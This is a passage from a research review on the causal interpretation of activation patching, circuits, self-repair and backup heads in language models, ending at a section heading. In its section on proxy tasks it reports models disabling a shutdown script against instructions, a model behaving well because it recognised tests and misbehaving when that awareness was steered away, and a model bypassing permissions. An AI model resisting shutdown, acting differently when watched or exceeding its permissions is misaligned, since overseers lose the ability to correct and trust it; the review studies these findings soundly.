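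Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, chosen to cover several lines of research. A single coder searched the main texts. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as the size of an ablation effect as causal support without stating what else the causal claim required, and another three did so partly. One of the five was Wang and colleagues' study of the two-names task. That classification seems a little harsh, since Wang and colleagues themselves discovered the backup heads, which are the sort of alternative pathway that Lin and Liu worry about.

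For a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders worked independently from each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and line of research. They also found no section on identification assumptions, but this result was almost guaranteed because an abstract can't contain a section. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts on the ground that readers see them first, but that supports only a claim about abstracts. The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that offered a validation score in place of assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The ten full texts are better evidence, but the sample is small, and neither audit shows how common the practice is in the field.

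### A single logged run

Both audits suggest that researchers often word their results loosely, but patching may still be able to answer some counterfactual questions. The Eiffel Tower example is a good test of whether it can.

The prompt and the weights fix every activation in the original run, as they do for name mover head 9.9, so abduction has no unknown values to infer. The weights also supply the equations that patching supposedly lacks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise treats a transformer as a structural causal model whose internal values follow deterministically from external conditions.

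The result in this example can be worked out without running the patch. Joshi and colleagues define each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's alone. So if the patch replaces layer 5 at every position, all the later layers compute what they compute for the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Rome" if it answers "Rome" to that prompt. A patch to one head or one position would have to be run. The same argument works for replacing all of layer 6 or layer 20, so the result is no evidence that layer 5 in particular stores locations. Joshi and colleagues also decline to conclude that it does.

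The rule that interventions don't settle counterfactuals has a known exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) examines when the results of interventions completely determine counterfactual probabilities, and gives fully deterministic causal models as a simple case where they do. If every intervention has only one possible outcome, there is only one way to combine the outcomes for an individual case, so two models that agree on the results of every intervention must also agree about that case. A language model with known weights, one fixed prompt and no random sampling meets this condition.

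Joshi and colleagues come close to granting this. The last row of the refusal table allows the claim that a certain change would have caused a refusal on this run, which an experimenter can support by making the change and running the model. Their codebook lists "counterfactual patching" at level 3, with a sample finding that begins "For THIS prompt, had activation been x". Elsewhere they leave open the research question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual. It seems always to do so when the experimenter sets raw activations to a stated value, on a logged prompt with known weights, and keeps any random draws the same.

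Part of the disagreement may come from the word "counterfactual". The website of ICML, a large machine learning conference, has carried two versions of the abstract that use the word differently. In one, a counterfactual claim is about the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. In the other, counterfactuals are predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. An experimenter can settle the first kind of claim by carrying out the intervention. The second kind is much closer to the question of what the model would have done in a changed situation, and a single patched run is indeed weak evidence for such claims.

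When a model samples its text at random, there is some choice in how to treat the randomness. Ravfogel and colleagues argued that a counterfactual about sampled text should reuse the original noise. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) instead treats the randomness as part of how the model works. Pearl's three levels then collapse into one, at least when we condition only on the variable at the start of the causal chain. What the model might have output under another prompt has the same distribution as what it does output under that prompt, although the two still differ in meaning because only the first is about what might have happened.

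Lin and Liu's assumptions help show when a claim needs more support than a single run can give. Suppose a patch makes GPT-2 small answer "John" by switching on a dormant circuit. Pathway exclusivity fails, but it is still true that this run would have output "John" with this activation. The assumption matters once the researcher also claims that the model normally reaches its answers through the same pathway.

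### Averages and single prompts

The case for the interventional reading is much stronger when results are averages, as most published results are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a reported patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests. A different population can give a different average, and many patterns of individual effects can produce the same average.

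Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly, but only 60 of the 100 after a researcher ablates a head. How many of the 90 correct answers would the ablation have changed to wrong ones?

- If it never corrects a wrong answer, all 60 correct answers come from the original 90, so it spoiled 30.
- If it corrects all 10 wrong answers, only 50 of the 60 come from the original 90, so it spoiled 40.

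The two accuracy figures therefore tell us only that the ablation reverses between 33% and 44% of the correct answers.

The researcher can find the exact number by counting, since the same 100 prompts went through the network twice. For the prompts in the experiment, then, whether a paper can support claims about single cases depends mostly on which results people save and publish. A paper that gives only a mean effect supports only a claim about the mean. A table of results per prompt would also support claims about each of those prompts, but neither would support a claim about a prompt that nobody ran.

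The size of the parts also affects how much an average hides. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, using 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they scored the parts of the network with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The circuit for a task consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

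The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's own circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons. A second scoring method gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Ablating the shared neurons still hurt performance on most tasks, so the neuron-level circuits were not just noise. But using a neuron-level task circuit to explain a particular answer would typically miss about 96% of the neurons that scored highest on that prompt.

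The larger parts have the opposite weakness. With the main scoring method, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task by only 0.7 percentage points less, on average, than ablating the task's own circuit. The circuits overlap heavily and consist largely of the same MLP layers. Such a circuit may therefore be necessary for a task without being specific to it.

### Necessary components and unique mechanisms

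Joshi and colleagues class necessity as a counterfactual claim that patching doesn't establish, though they recommend noising as a practical step towards testing it. By their own formula, however, a component set is necessary on an input if zeroing it would have changed the output, and we can check that with one more run. The run shows exactly what zeroing does on that input, but it leaves open the removal question of whether zero is a fair substitute for the component's absence.

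Their codebook also includes a stronger sense of necessity, and its example of evidence for it is that no alternative achieves the same behaviour. This is a claim about every other component in the network. Ablating only one component can't support it, and assuming it without testing is risky because other components may be redundant with the ablated one.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined such alternatives exhaustively on a small scale. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar questions that require two steps, for example from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. While a small language model processed the full question, Yavuz patched 12 selected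 neurons with their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?").

Across three models, patching 12 selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then patched all 4,096 possible subsets of the selected neurons. In the *Lion King* question, as few as 4, 7 or 8 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference without the other. A researcher who patched only the full set could easily miss this and report that these 12 neurons control the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results.

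The levels don't help much with these results. Each measurement compares the same network on one prompt with and without a stated change, so it supports a claim about that particular run. Together, the measurements show that the full group was often unnecessary and that no single subset was *the* cause of the change. A researcher could know every counterfactual about a run and still have no unique mechanism to report. This is a problem of identifiability, the other half of Joshi and colleagues' argument.

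In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made the same point with networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that each could compute XOR alone. On average, the neurons in each sub-network could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 readings. Larger networks usually had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

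Those are toy networks, and a language model that has to fit thousands of tasks into its weights might leave less room for alternatives. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits are not unique in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is therefore safer to write "a circuit for this task" than "the circuit" unless the researcher has searched for others.

### Claims about concepts

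Testing a claim such as "if the model had been honest here, it would have admitted the mistake" requires somebody to specify which activations would count as honest, because the weights give us equations for activations but not for honesty. Replaying the run exactly doesn't check that choice. For claims like this, Joshi and colleagues are right that patching lacks the structural model it needs.

Calling Yavuz's neurons "Simba neurons" would be misleading, even though patching them with values from the first question makes the model say "Simba". Values from an unrelated question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, typically by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect was a general disturbance that had nothing to do with Simba.

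Joshi and colleagues look for a remedy in causal representation learning, a field that studies when one can recover underlying variables from data. One of their examples is a method that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Even when it recovers a concept, one still has to intervene to find out whether the model uses that concept to produce its output.

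The two sides disagree less about concepts than the argument about levels suggests. Geiger, Harding and Icard also deny that a successful swap is enough to explain a network, and they ask whether the explanation still works on inputs that weren't used to find it. Joshi and colleagues want assumptions that explain beforehand why it should work and predict where it will fail. Such assumptions would be especially useful for inputs that nobody can test in advance, but it is hard to know whether they hold for a concept like honesty.

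## The view that a finding is worth what it predicts

A developer could leave the dispute over levels open, use a finding to make a prediction, and check that prediction on a case that wasn't used to reach the finding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue for working this way. Their interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering networks almost completely and now judges its work by results on concrete tasks.

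### Patching as a way to narrow hypotheses

On this view, patching comes early in an investigation. Patching between two prompts that differ only in who gives the drink can identify a few heads to study further. Researchers can then study how GPT-2 small selects between the names, even if they don't know how it predicts that a name comes next.

The result has been shown only for those prompts. A head that moves names in these sentences may do something unrelated in computer code, and patching on name prompts would not reveal it. To find out, a researcher has to predict what the head will do on other text, or design an input that should break the supposed mechanism. Wang and colleagues designed such an input by adding a sentence about Mary to the prompt.

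Nanda and colleagues call checks like these proxy tasks, because they stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet, such as detecting deception in future systems. The check can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. For example, if a single direction in activation space carries refusal, then ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does.

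Some predictions about a model can be tested without access to its activations. Researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as it solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) suggested that it was confused, since it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. If so, a clearer instruction should help. When the researchers added that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied. This directly shows how changing the situation changed the behaviour, though only for this model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

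A second example is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. An Anthropic team then steered the model by subtracting a vector for awareness of being evaluated from its activations, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. That may be how often Sonnet would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test, but Nanda and colleagues point out that the vector might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. They doubt that this happened, but the change in behaviour alone doesn't rule it out.

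### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if whatever produced the success also holds beyond the proxy. Several explanations of a model's internals may fit the proxy equally well but perform differently on the real goal. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Classifiers built on such features did well on data like their training data but failed when the data changed. They think an analysis of which features the training data could determine would have made this failure predictable.

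Nanda and colleagues present the same disappointing result as a success for their method. They expected these classifiers to generalise better than ordinary ones, tested this, found that they mostly didn't, and cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. They also warn that people who optimise for a proxy will fit its quirks. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend continually looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when it fails.

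Both sides accept that success may not carry over, but they disagree about what to do next. More testing is a good answer when someone can obtain the new data, but a weaker one for a future model or for behaviour that appears only when nobody is testing. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite complaint about *A Pragmatic Vision*, that it gives up too much. It argues that only methods that beat a baseline will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

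### Where to edit a fact

An early test of what patching can predict concerned factual knowledge and used a denoising form of causal tracing. The experimenter takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, restores the clean activations in one part of the network, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. In this example, the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring fairly early MLP layers had the largest average effect across many facts. ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to replace one fact with another, therefore edits a layer in that region.

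Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited the fact at each of those layers, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

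But tracing had little variation to explain. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% presumably reflects mostly the poor results there. This near-uniform success is also a problem for the original reasoning, because it means one can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, including layers where tracing suggests the fact isn't stored.

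Hase and colleagues then tried to make the two tasks more alike. In one variant, they edited the model to give the true answer to the noised prompt, which is the same answer that causal tracing is meant to restore. Tracing results were now related to edit success, but always editing a fairly early layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer. The tracing results may still be correct answers to a set-value question, about what the model outputs when certain activations return to their clean values, but choosing which weights to change is a question about a different intervention.

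Later work has added to these doubts but also found some uses for localisation. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts. *LACUNA* (2026) cites work that extends the result of Hase and colleagues to unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. It also points out that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and that checking one localisation method against another is circular. It therefore provides a testbed in which the location is known.

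Studies of unlearning often find that choosing components by mechanistic analysis works far better than choosing them at random. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes this to the type of task. Circuits for factual knowledge consist largely of MLP layers and tend to stay in place during further training, whereas circuits for skills that depend on attention, such as continuing a repeated sequence, are more likely to move. The studies' finding is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, because they compared tracing with always using a good layer, a much stronger baseline than random choice.

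### Predicting the effect of a different prompt

Developers usually care more about how a model would respond to a different prompt than about where to edit the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large set of questions about such responses, with known answers. Their pipeline, CHIVE, a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses language models to find odd behaviour in another model and investigate its causes by editing prompts.

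In the main test, the model under study, Google's Gemma-3-27B, answered 4,714 prompts 30 times each. The prompts came from a pool, about 90% of which came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes/no question that could be answered from a single response, such as whether the response misstates the range of a function.

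An Opus agent then looked for the cause, typically with 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same yes/no question about each response. The effect of an edit is the change in the percentage of "yes" answers. Karvonen and colleagues kept an investigation only if a judge model scored its evidence at least 8 out of 10.

One behaviour involved code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names seem to have caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained it. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, and adding a comment explaining what the parameters do reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%.

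Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points." They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims are hard to spot because each describes an edit that the agent had considered promising enough to try. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of the original 4,433 claims, of which 682 were true.

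Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in ordinary language.
- A **sparse autoencoder** lists the most active features, with a short description of each.

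The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
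| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped Gemini predict better than it did by just reading the conversation, and two made its predictions clearly worse. Allowing more or fewer tool calls made no real difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or with all 4,433 claims.

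The tools usually described both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only three. Its output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

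In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the lookup. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name, and so wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the autoencoder, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

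CHIVE tested tools that read activations, but not activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might approximate the prompt edit instead of predicting its result. It is unclear how close that approximation would be. Patching the S-inhibition heads approximated the edit closely, but the patched values came from prompts in which the roles were already exchanged. A fair test of patching could let the predictor patch in activations from other prompts, forbid it to run the edited prompt, and score its predictions against the same measured effects.

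The result matters most for causal claims that rest on reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues discuss examples from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, such as the claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy." This is reassuring only if it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions otherwise. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive and checking them by changing the prompt or the activations, although a change that isolates the supposed cause is often hard to design. Even a direction that reliably indicates deception may fail to change behaviour when researchers steer with it.

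The objection about proxies also applies to CHIVE. Similar tools had helped auditors find quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models, but that success did not carry over to CHIVE's naturally occurring behaviours. Likewise, failure on CHIVE may not carry over to more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple mistakes or odd choices whose causes a prompt edit can isolate. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result a bad sign for harder cases, which seems right because the tools failed where the answers were easiest to check.

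### Error bounds for a stated population

A prediction about an average effect also needs a margin of error. Researchers often run a few thousand patches and report a single number, even if they watched the results come in and could have stopped at a favourable moment. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee proposes a remedy that begins by writing down the quantity to estimate:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

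Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of inputs, $\Pi$ is the population of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, $Y$ is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean results that the patch closes. Asiaee counts negative scores as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, which simplifies the statistics but hides how far some patches move the result in the wrong direction or past the clean result.

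The choice of $\Pi$ can matter a lot. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test whether the simplified network still matched the original, he swapped the values of some of these units between two images in both networks and compared the networks' answers. They agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

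The next step is to put bounds on $\theta$. If a researcher decides in advance to run $n$ tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed average with a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. With 2,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.030. But suppose the researcher looks at the results after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and stops as soon as they look good. Every look is another chance to be fooled by a lucky streak, so the real probability of error can exceed 5%.

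A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every test, with a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain $\theta$. One way to build it is to divide the total error probability, $\delta = 0.05$, among all possible sample sizes, allowing $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ after $n$ tests. These probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so the guarantee holds however long the experiment runs. The researcher can check the results at any time, but the half-width after 2,000 tests is 0.070, more than twice what it was before. Asiaee also uses a method based on betting, which gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

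On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, the betting method reduced the half-width after 2,000 tests to about 0.005. Patching circuits of 3 to 13 heads closed between 96% and 97% of the gap on average. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. For a circuit of three name mover heads, the betting method needed 110 tests.

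Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population. Anyone who tests many components and reports the best one needs wider intervals. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ by the number of components. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this would increase the fixed plan's half-width from 0.030 to about 0.047.

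These bounds apply only to the inputs and interventions that the researcher specified. Asiaee says explicitly that the bounds can't show whether the score measures the right thing or whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

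## Backup components and self-repair

Suppose two shooters fire at the same bottle at the same instant and both hit it. If either shot had been missing, the other would still have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a case of preemption, the second shooter is a reserve who fires only if the first doesn't. The first shooter breaks the bottle, so the reserve doesn't fire. The bottle would still have broken without the first shot, even though that shot is clearly the one that broke it.

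If a researcher ablates a component and another one takes over, the model may give the same answer as before. It is then true that the model would have answered the same without the component. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the component did nothing in the original run, where it may have produced the answer and preempted the backup.

### Chains and contingencies

The philosopher David Lewis made the underlying test precise in 1973. In Mueller's summary (*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, 2024), an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted whenever they ablate a component and look for a change.

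Lewis considered dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary, because a chain of dependences is also sufficient. This makes the first shot a cause of the breaking despite the reserve shooter. Once the bullet is in the air, the reserve has already lowered her rifle, so the breaking depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first shot.

Chains of dependence cause trouble in other cases, because dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her ducking depends on the boulder, and her survival depends on her ducking. But she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved, so it seems odd to say that the boulder saved her life.

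Mueller expects the same thing to happen often in neural networks. Dependence does carry over from A to C if every path between them runs through B and A can bring about any value of B. A single neuron or head rarely meets these conditions, since many other components influence B and many paths avoid it. A head may therefore strongly affect a neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output.

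A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will miss such heads. Mueller found an example in a circuit that Pythia 70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing that showed how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of on the output, and found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

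Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed another remedy for preemption, which is to test dependence under a *contingency*, meaning that we hold some other variables at chosen values during the test. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be 1 if the first and second shooters fire, and let $B$ be 1 if the bottle breaks. With a reserve shooter, the equations are

$$A_2 = 1 - A_1, \qquad B = \max(A_1, A_2).$$

The actual values are $A_1 = 1$, $A_2 = 0$ and $B = 1$. If we set $A_1$ to 0 and let the other variables respond, $A_2$ becomes 1 and the bottle still breaks. If we also hold $A_2$ at its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole. The breaking depends on the first shot when $A_2$ is held at 0, so the first shot is a cause.

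Overdetermination needs a stronger contingency. Both shooters fired, so the first shot makes a difference only if we imagine that the second shooter didn't fire. Early versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition allow this within limits and count each shot as a cause. A later version by Halpern only allows variables to be held at their actual values, and counts the two shots together as the cause.

In a network, the preemption test ablates one component while freezing later ones at their values from the original run. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that ordinary ablation finds the component that normally produces the effect but misses its backup. However, ablation finds the first component only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss. If it does, ablating either component alone leaves the output unchanged, just as a bottle still breaks if the first shooter is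 stopped and a second one hits it.

Mueller also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Similar components usually add to each other's effects, so ablating any one of them still has some effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of such partial redundancy. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another, it has to prefer an end year later than the start year. Ablating MLP layer 1 weakens this preference by 0.37 logits, and ablating MLP layer 2 weakens it by 0.52. Ablating both weakens it by 1.11, more than the sum of the separate effects (0.89). Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ablating them one at a time understates their combined effect.

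### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in 2022 while checking whether their circuit was missing any parts. After knocking out the three name movers, they measured every head's *direct effect*, the part of its influence that reaches the logits without passing through other heads. They labelled the eight strongest new heads "backup name movers", though only four closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, and the remaining two mainly followed "John".

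This led Wang and colleagues to test their circuit with some heads removed. To test *completeness*, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the sets were random or consisted of one functional group. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still incomplete. To test *minimality*, they checked whether each head made a difference once some set of other heads had been removed. All 26 heads did, although some changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

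Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them. A year later, *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, ruled this out as a general explanation by showing similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

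The team used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and compared the drop in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect. The drop should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also damage later layers that rely on the ablated one. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

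Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts and whole layers to ordinary text and single heads. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and an ablation removes this contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

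Rushing and Nanda found that ablating many of the later-layer heads triggered self-repair on average, in models of several families and sizes up to Llama-7B. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes the rest of the model compensated for almost none of the head's lost effect, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction. They doubted that any single mechanism or simple rule could explain self-repair, but they identified two contributors to it.

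The less obvious one is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into logits. It divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and all the remaining contributions grow. If no later component reacts,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}.$$

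If a correct token has a logit of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. Rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the loss, without any other head or neuron compensating for the missing head.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where the head matters most. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw values were often extreme, and they acknowledge that the 30% may partly reflect how often LayerNorm's rescaling outweighs the head's whole direct effect.

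The other contributor to self-repair is a small number of neurons that normally reduce a logit that earlier components have raised. Rushing and Nanda call this reduction *erasure* and its disappearance after an ablation *anti-erasure*. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the loss of one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

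Ablating a head can give the same result whether a later component was erasing part of the head's output or acts as a backup for it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron erases part of this by subtracting 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. The numbers are the same if the later component is instead a backup head that contributes nothing until the ablation and then adds 0.7. The first head's net effect in the original run was 0.3 with the neuron but 1 with the backup, so the ablation understates it only in the backup case. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to check what the later component contributed before the ablation.

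### The backup heads measured again

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small. They took 1,000 prompts from the two-names task and paired each with a corrupted version containing three unrelated names. They measured how much noising each head lowered the logit difference, once with the three name movers intact and once with all three already ablated. A positive effect in the table means the head pushes the model's output toward the right name.

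| Head | Usual behaviour | Effect with name movers intact | Effect with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 |
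| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Of the four heads that most resemble name movers, only 10.6 gains noticeably, though all four should be natural backups. Head 10.2, which copies both names, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 and fits the description of a backup much better.

The largest changes come from heads that had been working against the right name. Head 11.2 switches from hurting to helping. So does 10.7, which Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover rather than a backup, and its effect changes by about 1.5 logits. This interaction works both ways, so ablating the name movers would cause a loss about 1.5 logits larger if 10.7 were already ablated. Much of the apparent backup therefore comes from heads that stop opposing a signal once it is gone.

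Wang and colleagues' measurements could still be correct. They measured direct effects and used average activations for the knockout, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used activations from individual prompts. A head could write the correct name more strongly after the knockout while later heads cancel the increase. But "backup" is a misleading label for heads 10.10 and 10.1, which contribute about 0.1 logits whether or not the name movers are knocked out.

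Name mover head 9.6 has one of the strongest direct effects in favour of the right name, but ablating it alone raised the logit difference by 0.47. Ranking all 144 heads by the effect of ablating them would put it third from the bottom, among the heads that hurt performance.

### Repair in larger models

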